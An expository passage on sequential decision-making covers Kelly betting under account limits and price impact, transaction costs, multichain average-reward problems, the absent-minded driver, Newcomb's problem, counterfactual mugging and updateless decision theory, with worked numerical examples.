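Since c_{k−1} is at least 0.0201, the 10 per cent stake is better in every round but the last. Her best policy is to stake 10 per cent nine times and then 20 per cent, which adds about 0.156 in total. If she starts with 100 dollars, this policy is worth as much to her as a certain 117 dollars.

The policy rule and the forward-looking action rule both lead her to this policy. The bookmaker responds only to actions, so the agreement theorem still applies. Under the myopic action rule, she stakes 20 per cent at once and loses the account, a result worth 102 dollars to her.

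In the earlier games, an agent with logarithmic utility only needed to look one round ahead. *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting* (2024) relies on the same property when it maximises expected log wealth one step at a time. The property depends on the agent being offered the same bets later, whatever she stakes now.

Bettors with other utility functions should protect the account too. One who maximises expected dollars should stake 10 per cent nine times and then everything, for a mean of 143 dollars instead of 120. If the bettor with utility −1/w follows the myopic rule, she stakes her preferred 10.1 per cent, goes over the limit, and gives up later rounds worth nearly 10 dollars to her for an improvement worth about a millionth of her wealth.

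Patience is less valuable if the game may end early for other reasons. If each round has more than about a 75 per cent chance of being the last, the bettor with logarithmic utility should stake 20 per cent immediately.

### Stakes that worsen their own odds

A large bet can also move the price at which the bettor makes it. Suppose that when she stakes a share f of her wealth, the odds fall from 1 to 1 − f. Her growth rate becomes

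0.6 ln(1 + f(1 − f)) + 0.4 ln(1 − f),

and setting its slope to zero gives 0.8f² − 1.1f + 0.1 = 0, or f ≈ 0.098. The best stake drops from 20 per cent to about 9.8 per cent, with a growth rate of 0.0096. If she stakes 20 per cent anyway, her growth rate is slightly negative.

She can't fix this by putting the worsened odds into the standard Kelly formula. The formula gives a stake of 13.7 per cent at the odds which that stake produces, and this earns only 0.0081. The formula treats the odds as fixed, but each extra dollar worsens them for all the dollars she has already staked.

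Racetracks produce this effect through pooled betting, in which the winners share the losers' money. If other people have put n dollars on heads and y dollars on tails, and the track takes no fee, a winning stake of x dollars on heads earns a profit of

x · y/(n + x).

The same formula appears in online prediction markets, where people bet on events by buying "yes" or "no" shares. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) models an automated dealer that sets prices by keeping the product of its yes and no share reserves constant. If n and y are its reserves of no and yes shares, a buyer of yes shares earns exactly the profit above. The paper also derives how much a trader with logarithmic utility should spend. The table applies this solution to a bettor with 100 dollars and the 60 per cent coin.

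| Money already on each side | Best stake | Growth rate | Growth rate if she stakes 20 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.61 | 0.0101 | 0.0032 |
| 1,000 | 18.38 | 0.0183 | 0.0182 |
| 10,000 | 19.83 | 0.0199 | 0.0199 |

*Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates* (2017) treats the final odds as fixed because a bettor of modest wealth hardly moves them in a major pool. The table suggests that this assumption is harmless once each side of the pool holds ten times her wealth. The paper also assumes that she bets last, because anyone who bets after her would change her odds.

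A myopic bettor who knows how her stake moves the odds can handle all of this, because the whole effect falls within the round. She goes wrong when the effect lasts. Suppose her first stake f gets even odds, but the odds in the second and final round are 1 − f. At odds b, the best second stake earns ln(1 + b) − 0.4 ln b − 0.673. Adding the growth from the first round and substituting b = 1 − f gives

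0.6 ln(1 + f) + ln(2 − f) − 0.673,

which is highest at f = 1/8. She should stake an eighth of her wealth and then, at odds of 7/8, a seventh, for a total of 0.0263. The myopic rule leads her to stake a fifth and then a tenth, for 0.0242. The state here is her wealth and the current odds.

Rasooly and Rozzi found that such effects can last a long time. In a field experiment on 817 markets on the platform Manifold, they raised the price by 5 percentage points in some markets, lowered it by 5 in others and left the rest alone. Other traders reversed part of the change, fastest in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. The markets were small enough that small bets could move their prices, and most of the experiment used a play currency that users could convert only into donations to charity. A follow-up with a currency redeemable for dollars gave broadly similar results.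 Markets with more traders were harder to move.

Kelly bettors can also respond to price changes they caused. *Meta-CTA Trading Strategies based on the Kelly Criterion* (2016) models funds that choose Kelly positions from past prices and ignore their own influence. Their trades move the price, and they adjust their positions to the new price in the next cycle.

### Trading costs and money already committed

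Without trading costs, a Kelly investor returns to the same mix of assets every period, so it doesn't matter what she held before. With costs, her current mix becomes part of the state. Jelito and Stettner (2026), in *Long-run risk-sensitive portfolio optimisation with proportional transaction costs*, study an investor who pays a percentage fee on every trade and can trade only at random moments. For an investor who maximises expected log growth and can trade once per period, their equation reads

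v(m) + λ = max over m′ of { ln s(m, m′) + E[ln R(m′)] + E[v(m″)] }.

Here m is her current mix and m′ the mix she switches to. After fees, she keeps a share s(m, m′) of her wealth. The market then multiplies what remains by R(m′), and price changes turn the mix into m″. The number λ is the best long-run growth rate, and v(m) measures how favourable m is as a starting point. A myopic investor would leave out the last term.

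Jelito and Stettner prove that the equation has a solution without assuming that the mix of assets settles into a stable long-run pattern. The same λ holds for every starting mix, because switching between any two mixes costs at most a fixed share of wealth, and paying that once does not change an average over an infinite future.

When trading is costly, the investor should trade only when her share reaches the edge of a certain range, instead of returning to the Kelly share every period. *Portfolio Choice with Transaction Costs* (2012) reports that this range is wide even when costs are small, and that the resulting loss is small. The 60 per cent coin shows why a bettor can tolerate small deviations, since staking 18 per cent instead of 20 lowers her growth rate only from 0.0201 to 0.0199.

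The range may shift as a deadline approaches, but *The dual optimizer for the growth-optimal portfolio under transaction costs* (2010) notes that the range's boundaries are constant when the investor maximises long-run growth.

Nagy and Rásonyi (2025), in *On the utility problem in a market where price impact is transient*, use a different state variable, the gap between buying and selling prices. In their model, each trade widens the gap, which then narrows gradually. They work backwards from a final date to prove that a best policy exists. Their theorem requires a utility function that has an upper limit and allows for debt, so it doesn't cover logarithmic utility.

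Limits on betting can also change a cautious person's attitude to risk. Suppose an investor with logarithmic utility can take or refuse a single bet of fixed size, which wins 2 dollars or loses 1 with equal probability. She should take it only if she has more than 2 dollars. If she has exactly 2 and is first offered a fair toss for 10 cents, winning the toss would make the bet worth taking and losing would make it worth refusing. The toss therefore raises her expected utility from 0.693 to 0.698, so she accepts it, although a person with logarithmic utility would normally refuse a fair gamble. In the earlier rounds of a longer problem, her choice depends on the value of the states she can reach, and that value can curve differently from her utility.

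A bet can also prevent later ones by tying up money. In the horse-racing model of *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026), accepting a race commits a bettor's capital for one further period. Suppose that each race offers even odds on a horse whose chance of winning is equally likely to be 55 or 60 per cent, and that she must miss the next race whenever she bets. Kelly stakes give an expected log growth of 0.0050 on the weaker horses and 0.0201 on the stronger ones. She averages 0.0063 per race if she bets whenever she can, but 0.0067 if she waits for the stronger horses, so she should turn down some favourable bets.

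Proebsting's paradox has the same source. A fair coin pays two to one, and a Kelly bettor stakes a quarter of her wealth. Before the toss, the odds on new bets rise to five to one, and she adds another 22.5 per cent. Her total of 47.5 per cent is more than the 40 per cent she would have staked at five to one from the start. If she had known that better odds would come with probability one half, her best stake at two to one would have been zero.

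### What happens to the long-run growth rate

The standard growth model in *Optimal Betting* (2025) assumes that returns are independent and follow the same distribution in every round, and that the bettor always stakes the same share of their wealth. The law of large numbers then gives each policy a single growth rate. When rounds differ, this rate may not be a useful guide.

Suppose a betting pool starts each race with 1,000 dollars on either side. However much the bettor stakes, she can't win more than the 1,000 dollars on the other side. Her long-run growth rate, which is the logarithm of her wealth divided by the number of races as that number grows, therefore can't be above zero, and never betting ties for the best policy. But once she is rich, she can stake about 225 dollars per race for a mean profit of about 20. *Managing losses in exotic horse race wagering* (2015) traces the calculation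 of such profit-maximising bets back to Isaacs in 1953. Although the long-run growth rate doesn't rank her policies, she can still rank them by expected log wealth after a hundred races.

In other problems, the growth rate depends on where the bettor starts. If the bookmaker's game never ends, the best long-run rate is 0.0150 starting with an open account and zero starting with a closed one. Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, study how to find good policies in such problems. If the agent can get from any state to any other, it can undo its mistakes, and the best average reward is the same from every starting state. If it can't, Yu and Heidt divide the states into regions within which the agent can move freely. They find the best average reward for staying in each region, then work out whether the agent should stay or leave.

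In the classical equations behind their method, the agent first keeps only the actions that preserve the best attainable average, then chooses among these by immediate reward and the relative value of the next state. With an open account, the first step rules out every stake above 10 per cent and the second selects 10 per cent. Without the second step, the bettor could sit out the first thousand rounds, since this wouldn't change her long-run average.

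An irreversible action can also have an uncertain result. Suppose that after the first stake above 10 per cent, the bookmaker removes the limit for ever with probability 0.8 and otherwise closes the account. The bettor's long-run growth rate will then be 0.0201 or zero. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the average from a starting state as a weighted average over the regions where the process can end up. In this example, the average is 0.8 × 0.0201 = 0.0161, although no single run has this long-run growth rate.

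A bettor with logarithmic utility should take the chance, since 0.0161 is more than 0.0150. Peters and Adamou's criterion favours whichever option almost certainly leaves her richer in the end, but here neither does, because the large stake leaves her richer than continuing at 10 per cent with probability 0.8. The right choice therefore depends on her utility function even over an endless future. The bettor with utility −1/w should keep to 10 per cent, because she has almost no use for a higher limit.

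Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, use irreversible losses to argue against maximising expected values. In their example, a delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery, minus one for each time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but carries a 1 per cent risk that someone destroys the robot, while a safe route takes 20. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80, yet a robot that always goes direct will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

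The example counts against the myopic rule, but not against expected value. Over 23 or more trips, always taking the safe route has the higher expected total. For a fixed number of trips, backward induction gives a policy much like the one for the bookmaker: take the safe route until eleven trips remain, then go direct. Baumann and colleagues also use the previous section's coin, which multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 and is a stronger case for their view.

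### Actions that impair later choices

So far the bettor has always been able to carry out her later choices, but some actions take that ability away. Suppose she plays two rounds with the 60 per cent coin, and losing a stake of more than 10 per cent of her money upsets her so much that she bets half of what remains in the next round, whatever she had planned. Betting half gives her a growth rate of −0.0340.

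If she overlooks this, she plans to stake 20 per cent twice and expects to gain 0.0403. In fact this plan earns

0.0201 + 0.6 × 0.0201 − 0.4 × 0.0340 = 0.0186.

She does better by staking 10 per cent first, which keeps her calm, and then 20 per cent, for a total of 0.0352. Looking ahead helps her only if she also predicts correctly what she will do. The policy rule fails in the same way if her list includes policies she can't carry out.

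She can repair both rules by adding her condition to the state. She chooses her stake only when she is calm, and treats it as something to predict, like the coin, when she is upset. Both rules then recommend staking 10 per cent followed by 20. By the same calculation, she should be willing to pay about half a per cent of her wealth to a friend who could reliably hold her to 20 per cent in the second round.

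*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) gives a general model of such cases. It adds to the usual states, actions and rewards a probability that each action is carried out, given the current state and the agent's policy. If this probability depends only on the state and the action the policy prescribes in it, the bettor can treat her intended stake as her action, and everything above still applies. But the model also allows the probability to depend on what the policy prescribes in other states, including states the agent never reaches. The environment then responds to the policy itself, so adding more facts about past actions to the state no longer solves the problem.

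## What if the environment responds to the policy itself?

In the games so far, the probability of the next observation, P(o | h, a), depended only on the history h and the action a. If someone predicts the agent or reads its instructions, this probability can depend on the whole policy π, giving P(o | h, a, π). What the agent would do after tails can then change what it gets after heads. This invalidates the proof that the policy rule and the forward-looking action rule agree, because that proof requires the value of continuing from a history to depend only on choices made there and later.

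A related problem arises without any predictor, when an agent can't tell two of its own decisions apart.

### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. He should leave the highway at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

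He therefore can't follow the policy "continue, then exit". He can only choose a probability p of continuing, which applies at every exit he reaches. He takes the second exit with probability p(1 − p) and passes both with probability p², so

EU(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

His expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Always continuing gives 1, and tossing a fair coin at each exit gives 1.25. Randomising helps him only because he must use the same instruction at both exits. Piccione and Rubinstein show that an expected-utility agent who never meets two indistinguishable situations on one path can always do as well without randomising.

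Now suppose he sets out with p = 2/3 and reaches an exit. In three trips he reaches the first exit three times and the second exit twice on average, so he gives probability 0.6 to being at the first. If he considers continuing with some new probability q from here on, he gets

0.6 · (4q − 3q²) + 0.4 · (4 − 3q).

Keeping q = 2/3 is worth 1.6, but switching to q = 1/3 is worth 1.8, the maximum. So he seems to have a reason to change his plan, although his preferences are the same and he always knew he would reach an exit.

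If the driver adopted a policy of continuing with probability q = 1/3, his expected payoff from the start would be only 1. The calculation changes what he does at both exits but keeps the 0.6 probability of being at the first exit, which came from the old policy. If he continues a third of the time, that probability should be 0.75, and he would then want to continue half the time. The only policy he would not want to change after recalculating this way is p = 4/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19 from the start.

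The conflict disappears if he treats his behaviour at the other exit as fixed and asks only what to do at this one. Exiting now is worth 0.6 · 0 + 0.4 · 4 = 1.6. If he continues from the first exit, his expected payoff is 1/3 · 4 + 2/3 · 1 = 2, so continuing now is worth 0.6 · 2 + 0.4 · 1 = 1.6. Since the two values are equal, he has no reason to depart from p = 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that under the best ex ante policy, he can never gain by changing only the current decision. The same is true of some bad policies, because improving them would require changing two decisions at once.

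Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry think this is the right way to reason, since a driver at one exit can't determine what he does at the other. They argue in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that planning and acting involve different considerations but that there is no paradox. They repeat in *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997) that the best decision at the planning stage is also best at the exit.

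In a reply to their critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein ask why the driver should think that changing his action now tells him nothing about what he will do in identical circumstances later. They also reject Itzhak Gilboa's proposal to treat the driver as two independent agents, either of whom may act first. Those agents could settle on a plan where one always exits and the other always continues, which yields 2 on average, but a driver who follows one instruction at both exits can't achieve this. Piccione and Rubinstein don't settle on a solution of their own, and consider several ways of analysing the problem reasonable.

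They think the paradox is strongest for a driver who can't randomise. His best plan is always to continue, which is worth 1. At an exit, he gives equal probability to each location, so exiting seems to be worth 2. Treating his choice at the other exit as fixed doesn't help, because exiting just this once also seems to be worth 2.

The absent-minded driver's outcome depends only on what he does. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* still relates the case to problems about predictors because the driver's two decisions are correlated, though here the correlation comes from his poor memory.

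### Newcomb's problem and simulated agents

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the best-known problem about a predictor. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, or left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing.

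Evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing because that choice is evidence that the million is there. Causal decision theory recommends two-boxing because the choice can't change what the boxes contain, and taking both brings 1,000 dollars more either way.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask whether a causal agent could one-box if it were unsure where it is. Suppose the predictor works by simulating the agent. An agent inside the simulation causes the predictor to fill or not fill the box. If the agent gives probability ½ to being simulated, then one-boxing is better by

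½ · 1,000,000 − ½ · 1,000 = 499,500 dollars.

The idea also works for a predictor who is right only 75 per cent of the time. Such a predictor might toss a coin, fill the box at random after heads, and simulate the agent after tails. There is one real decision after heads, and one real and one simulated decision after tails. If the agent counts decisions as the driver counts exits, it assigns a probability of 1/3 to being simulated, and one-boxing is better by about 332,667 dollars. One-boxing is also better ex ante, with an expected value of 750,000 dollars against 251,000 for two-boxing.

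For the general case, Cooper and colleagues let other parts of the world depend on the agent's policy in any way, provided that small changes in the policy have smooth effects. They then give the agent beliefs about which part of the world it might be acting as, with more weight on parts that act more often or respond more strongly to its policy. With these beliefs, a policy passes the causal test exactly when its ex ante expected utility changes at a zero or negative rate as probability begins to shift towards any given action. The best policy always meets this condition, so a causal agent who expects to follow it has no reason to depart from it.

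Other policies can meet the condition too, as one of their examples about twins shows. After a robbery, Dorothea and her twin Theodora can each stay silent or testify against the other. Theodora has to decide twice, without remembering the first time, and counts as silent only if she stays silent both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both are silent, 2 if both testify, 5 if only she testifies and 0 if only Theodora does. If Dorothea stays silent with probability p, she thinks that Theodora stays silent on each occasion with probability

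F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora would behave this way if she simulated Dorothea three times on each occasion, then copied the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. Dorothea's ex ante expected utility is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)².

| Policy that passes the causal test | Ex ante expected utility |
|---|---|
| Always testify (p = 0) | 2.08 |
| Stay silent with p ≈ 0.36 | 1.68 |
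| Stay silent with p ≈ 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last policy is the best available, and the middle one is the worst. The middle policy passes because Dorothea's expected utility is flat at that point, so she sees no difference between her two actions. Cooper and colleagues therefore show that a causal agent can justify the best policy, but it could also justify much worse ones.

Their result also fails for some environments that react abruptly, for example when a predictor checks whether the agent randomises at all. They prove that in at least one such problem, the best policy fails the causal test under any beliefs that meet two modest requirements. The agent must give some probability to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, and none to being in a situation that can't arise under its policy.

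The ex ante standpoint here is also evidential, because a policy is evaluated by supposing that the agent learns it will follow that policy. Choosing policies from an earlier standpoint doesn't by itself lead to one-boxing. If the predictor had worked from the agent's DNA at birth, a causal agent choosing a policy at any later time would still choose to two-box, because the policy couldn't affect the prediction.

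### Evidence from one action or from a whole policy

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) extends both theories to agents that act and observe repeatedly. In its model, a hidden state s can influence both what the agent observes and what it does. The agent's model gives every action positive probability so that the agent can work out what it would learn by taking any of them.

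In Newcomb's problem, the hidden state is the content of the opaque box, which is full or empty with equal probability. If the predictor is 99 per cent reliable, the agent one-boxes with probability 0.99 when the box is full and two-boxes with probability 0.99 when it is empty. One-boxing then has an evidential value of 990,000 dollars and two-boxing 11,000. The causal values are 500,000 and 501,000. An evidential agent one-boxes whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. Philosophers disagree about which choice is rational. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31 per cent favoured two-boxing and 21 per cent one-boxing.

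For a series of choices, they calculate the value of a policy from each history step by step. If a is the action that π prescribes at h, then

V(π, h) = Σ P\*(o) · [u(o) + V(π, hao)], summed over all o.

Here u(o) is the utility of the next observation, and hao is the history after the agent takes a and observes o. The theories use different probabilities for P\*(o).

| Theory | Probability of the next observation |
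|---|---|
| Action-evidential | P(o \| h, a), which counts the next action as evidence |
| Policy-evidential | P(o \| h, π), which counts all of the agent's future actions under π as evidence |
| Causal | P(o \| h, do(a)), which counts neither as evidence |

The symbol do(a) means that the agent sets its action from outside the model, so the action carries no information about the hidden state. The causal probability is therefore

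P(o | h, do(a)) = Σ P(s | h) · P(o | s, h, a), summed over all s.

The action-evidential formula is the same except that P(s | h, a) replaces P(s | h).

A causal theory that sets the whole future policy gives the same answer as one that sets only the next action. Everitt and colleagues prove this as their Proposition 7. Suppose the agent sets all its future actions at once. For a given hidden state, the probability of a series of future observations is

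P(o₁ | s, h, a₁) · P(o₂ | s, h, a₁, o₁, a₂) · …

The probabilities of the agent's own actions don't appear, because the agent has set those actions. The probability of o₁ alone is the sum of the products over every possible series of later observations. The later factors add up to one, leaving only the first factor. Averaging over s with weights P(s | h) then gives the formula for do(a). So later actions can't cause earlier observations, and because the agent sets them, they aren't evidence about those observations either.

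The proof depends on the model's assumption that actions influence only later events. If a predictor reads the agent's program after the agent has chosen it, choosing the program is an action that comes before the prediction, and a causal agent will take into account how that choice affects the prediction.

In one of their examples, the agent can look inside the opaque box before choosing. The table gives each policy's value in dollars when the predictor is 99 per cent reliable.

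| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then one-box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, then two-box | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Don't look, one-box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look, two-box | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Look, one-box only if empty | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |
| Look, one-box only if full | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |

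An action-evidential agent values looking and then one-boxing at only $500,000. By the time it one-boxes, it already knows what is in the box, so its choice is no longer evidence about the contents. A policy-evidential agent values the same plan at $990,000 because, before it looks, it counts its later one-boxing as evidence about what is in the box.

But the policy-evidential agent wouldn't carry out this policy. All three theories require each action to be best at the moment of choice, given the agent's later choices. Once the agent sees the million dollars, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000, so it takes both boxes. It can foresee this, so it refuses to look, even though looking is free. The action-evidential agent also refuses to look. The causal agent doesn't mind looking, since it will take both boxes anyway.

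An agent that used the policy rule with these policy-evidential values would have no reason to avoid looking. The two one-boxing policies tie for the highest value, and the agent would carry out whichever it chose. Evaluating whole policies isn't enough to get this result if the agent can reconsider at every step.

In another of their examples, the agent can pay 300,000 dollars before the prediction to sign a contract that fines it 2,000 dollars for two-boxing. A causal agent signs, because the signature affects the prediction, and then one-boxes for a total of 700,000 dollars. The evidential agents expect to one-box anyway, so they don't sign. Without the contract, the causal agent expects 501,000 dollars, assuming an even chance that the box is full. If it realised that the predictor would probably foresee its two-boxing, it would expect only 11,000 dollars and would pay much more for a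 contract.

Evidential theory does worse in a different example. A parasite makes people want to pet cats and causes illness worth −10. Petting a kitten is worth 1. Half of all people have the parasite, and 80 per cent of infected people pet the kitten, compared with 20 per cent of healthy people. An evidential agent refuses to pet the kitten, because its expected value is −7 given petting and −2 given not petting. But petting doesn't cause the infection, so causal theory favours petting, with an expected value of −4 rather than −5.

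In a sequential version, the agent can first pay a doctor 4 to remove the parasite. Otherwise, it meets a kitten with probability 0.2 if it is infected and 1 if it is healthy. For an agent that wouldn't pet the kitten, skipping the doctor has an action-evidential value of about −4.3 and a policy-evidential value of about −3.5. The action-evidential agent therefore sees the doctor and the policy-evidential agent doesn't. Everitt and colleagues explain that the policy-evidential agent takes its willingness to leave a kitten alone as a sign of health.

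However, this result depends on treating a choice that doesn't matter as evidence. In the calculation, an agent that meets no kitten still makes a second choice between two labels, each with probability ½. Treating that choice as evidence halves the weight of the branch in which the agent is ill and meets no kitten. Without the second choice, the policy-evidential value would be about −5.1, and this agent would see the doctor too.

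The causal agent's decisions also depend on how the problem is described. If the hidden state is removed but all the probabilities of actions and observations stay the same, the money in the opaque box becomes a random result of the agent's choice. The evidential values don't change, but the causal agent now one-boxes. Everitt and colleagues say there is no general principle for deciding what belongs in the hidden state.

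### Counterfactual mugging

In Newcomb's problem, the agent always gets to make the choice that the predictor foresaw, but in counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009, it may not. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. After tails, he asks the agent for 100 dollars. After heads, he pays the agent Z dollars, but only if he predicts that it would have paid him after tails.

For an agent with wealth w, the policy of paying has the expected utility

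½ · u(w − 100) + ½ · u(w + Z),

and the policy of refusing is worth u(w). The value of the heads branch depends on what the agent would do after tails, which is impossible in an environment that responds only to actions. If the forward-looking action rule counts only what paying would cause, the agent refuses after tails, since paying then costs 100 dollars and brings nothing. (Whether it ought to pay once it has seen tails is a question for a later section.)

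Under the policy rule, the answer depends on Z and on how the agent scores its results. The table is for a wealth of 1,000 dollars.

| Scoring rule | Paying is the better policy if Z is above |
|---|---|
| Expected dollars | 100 |
| Expected √w | 105.27 |
| Expected ln w | 111.11 |
| Expected −1/w | 125 |
| Worst possible result | never |

For logarithmic utility, for example, 900 · (1,000 + Z) must exceed 1,000². So two agents can follow the policy rule and still disagree about an offer of 110 dollars, because they use different scoring rules.

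The predictor needn't be perfect. If he is right with probability q about payers and refusers alike, an agent that wants to maximize expected dollars should adopt the policy of paying when Z is above 100/(2q − 1). The threshold is 125 dollars for a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time and 200 dollars for one who is right 75 per cent.

The policy-evidential theory of Everitt and colleagues doesn't recommend paying here, even before the coin lands. Suppose the hidden state is whether the agent is the kind that pays, with equal probability either way. To evaluate the policy of paying, the agent conditions on its actual history being consistent with that policy. After heads, the history contains no decision about paying, so it is consistent with the policy whatever the agent would have done after tails. The agent therefore gives probability ½ to being a payer after heads, whichever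 policy it considers, so paying has a cost but no benefit. A theory that handles this problem has to treat the whole policy as evidence, including the parts the agent never uses.

Self-locating beliefs can help a causal agent here too. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent seeing tails whenever the coin really lands heads. An agent that sees tails is then equally likely to be real or simulated. Paying costs it 100 dollars if it is real and earns it Z dollars if it is simulated, so an agent that maximises expected dollars pays when Z is above 100, as it would under the policy rule. But the agent must accept that the coin it sees may not be the real one. Cooper and colleagues allow for this by letting an agent give some probability to being something whose real observations differ from its own.

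### Inflation and expectations

Ordinary people can also respond to a policy, because they act on what they expect others to do. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977) made this point about governments in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. In one of their examples, the government would rather have no houses on a flood plain. But once people have built houses there, the government's best action is to build dams to protect them, so people who foresee this build the houses.

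Their argument is best known for its application to inflation. In a simple version, the public forms an expectation e of inflation, and then the central bank chooses actual inflation x. Unexpected inflation raises employment for a while, and the bank would like to raise it by an amount that takes k points of unexpected inflation. Its loss is

L = x² + (x − e − k)².

A bank that chooses afresh in each period treats e as fixed. The slope of L is 2x + 2(x − e − k), so the bank minimizes L by setting x = (e + k)/2. The public knows how the bank chooses and forecasts correctly, so e = x. Both equations hold only when x = k. Inflation then surprises nobody, so employment doesn't rise, and the loss is k² + k² = 2k².

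If the bank can commit to a rule that the public believes, e equals x whatever rule it picks. The loss becomes x² + k², so zero inflation is best, with a loss of k². For k = 2, the loss is 8 if the bank chooses afresh each time and 4 if it follows the rule.

The rule is hard to keep because once the public expects zero inflation, the bank can reduce its loss to k²/2 by choosing x = k/2. A public that knows the bank will reconsider won't expect zero inflation.

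A more patient bank doesn't solve this if there is a known last period. The bank will choose x = k in that period, so its earlier choices can't change what the public expects then, and the same reasoning applies to every period before it. If people instead expected last year's inflation to continue, the environment would respond only to actions, and the forward-looking rule would work well. If the bank gave next year's loss a weight of β relative to this year's, its inflation over a long horizon would settle near (1 − β)k, so a very patient bank would end up close to zero inflation without any commitment.

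The central bank example also shows that a predictor doesn't have to be superhuman, since the public only needs to know the bank's aims and work out what it will do. However, the bank can often make its policy credible in advance, for instance by law, and a causal agent has good reason to do that. Newcomb's problem is harder for causal theory if the prediction is made before the agent can commit to anything.

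### Which environments do updateless theories cover?

For Soares and Fallenstein, the aim behind updateless theories is a procedure that finds the best available action in every setting, even where it is unclear which part of the world is the agent. They present updateless decision theory as a combination of two ideas, each of which extends the range of problems it can handle in a different way.

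One idea is to choose policies before taking observations into account. For example, suppose a blackmailer can predict a wealthy artificial agent from its source code. He can release a virus that will cost him and the agent at least 150 million dollars each unless the agent pays him 100 million. He releases it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, a causal agent pays, because 100 million is less than 150 million. An agent that chooses between policies sees that a policy of refusing prevents the blackmail, so it loses nothing. Unlike in counterfactual mugging, the best policy here prescribes an action for a situation that never arises if the agent follows the policy.

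Choosing policies can also correct a mistake that an evidential agent makes when it chooses single actions. In another of their examples, there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost the agent 150 million dollars. A researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and predicts whether the agent would pay him 100 million dollars if asked. He asks only if there is no scandal and he predicts payment, or if there is a scandal and he predicts refusal. Once asked, an evidential agent pays, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. If it chose a policy beforehand, it would choose to refuse, since the policy doesn't affect the chance of a scandal and a policy of paying would lead the researcher to ask for the money when there is none.

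If the same agent compares policies before any request arrives, neither policy is evidence of a scandal. An agent with a policy of paying loses 100 million dollars in 99.6 per cent of cases and 150 million in the rest, an average of 100.2 million. An agent with a policy of refusing loses 0.6 million on average.

Choosing policies isn't enough if the agent evaluates them causally and the predictor already has his information. Suppose the predictor is a blackmailer with a copy of the agent's original program, and the agent can rewrite itself after he takes the copy but before he decides whether to release the virus. The agent would do well to rewrite itself to refuse, because the blackmailer could predict that change from the original program. But a causal agent assumes it can't influence what the copy does, so it sees no benefit in rewriting itself and pays the blackmailer.

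The other idea addresses this by having the agent suppose, when it considers an action, that its decision procedure chooses that action wherever anyone runs or simulates it. For example, two identical programs might play a game in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If each program holds the other's action fixed, defecting is always better by 1. If each instead supposes that their shared procedure chooses the same action for both, cooperating gives 2 and defecting gives 1, so both cooperate.

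It is hard to say precisely what this supposition means. A deterministic program gives only one answer, so supposing that it gives a different one is supposing something logically impossible. Soares and Fallenstein admitted in 2014 that nobody had a fully satisfactory way to define such suppositions. Everitt and colleagues left them out of their model and agreed that updateless decision theory had not yet been explicitly formalised. Cooper and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the agent already knows how everything else depends on its policy. A complete updateless theory would have to supply that information.

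Even a complete theory wouldn't find a policy that is best in every environment. If someone rewarded only agents that give in to blackmail, refusing would be the worse policy. An agent therefore has to choose a prior, which is how much weight it gives each environment it might face, and it faces that choice again when it asks whether to keep to its policy.

Some environments also respond to how the agent decides, as well as to its policy. Soares and Fallenstein mention an agent that might overheat because some actions take more computation than others. Two programs could prescribe the same action at every history, yet only the slower one might make the agent overheat. Choosing the best mapping from histories to actions therefore doesn't determine what will happen.

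| What the environment responds to | Example | What the agent needs to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Actions it takes | A bookmaker who closes accounts | Actions, with their later effects |
| Actions it would take elsewhere | Counterfactual mugging | Whole policies |
| A copy that it can't influence causally | Blackmail using the original program | Policies, supposing that every copy gives the same answer |
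| How it computes its actions | Overheating | Programs |

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, 2012) proposes a model general enough for the last row. In this model, the environment computes the agent, can change its program, and limits its time and memory. The model ranks possible starting programs by the expected utility of placing each one in the environment. It covers both a predictor who reads the program and a program that runs too slowly.

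The ranking is general and suits a designer who chooses a program from outside, but it doesn't explain how the program itself should reason when it has to act. A program that tried to work out the ranking would use up time and memory, and might overheat before it finished.

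## Can an agent learn a good policy when the environment reacts to it?

A bettor can't calculate her Kelly stake on a coin if she doesn't know how often it lands heads. She can learn this as she bets, and over a long run of bets, learning it costs her little. Learning how a bookmaker will respond to her bets is harder, because the bet that reveals his response may also lead him to close her account.

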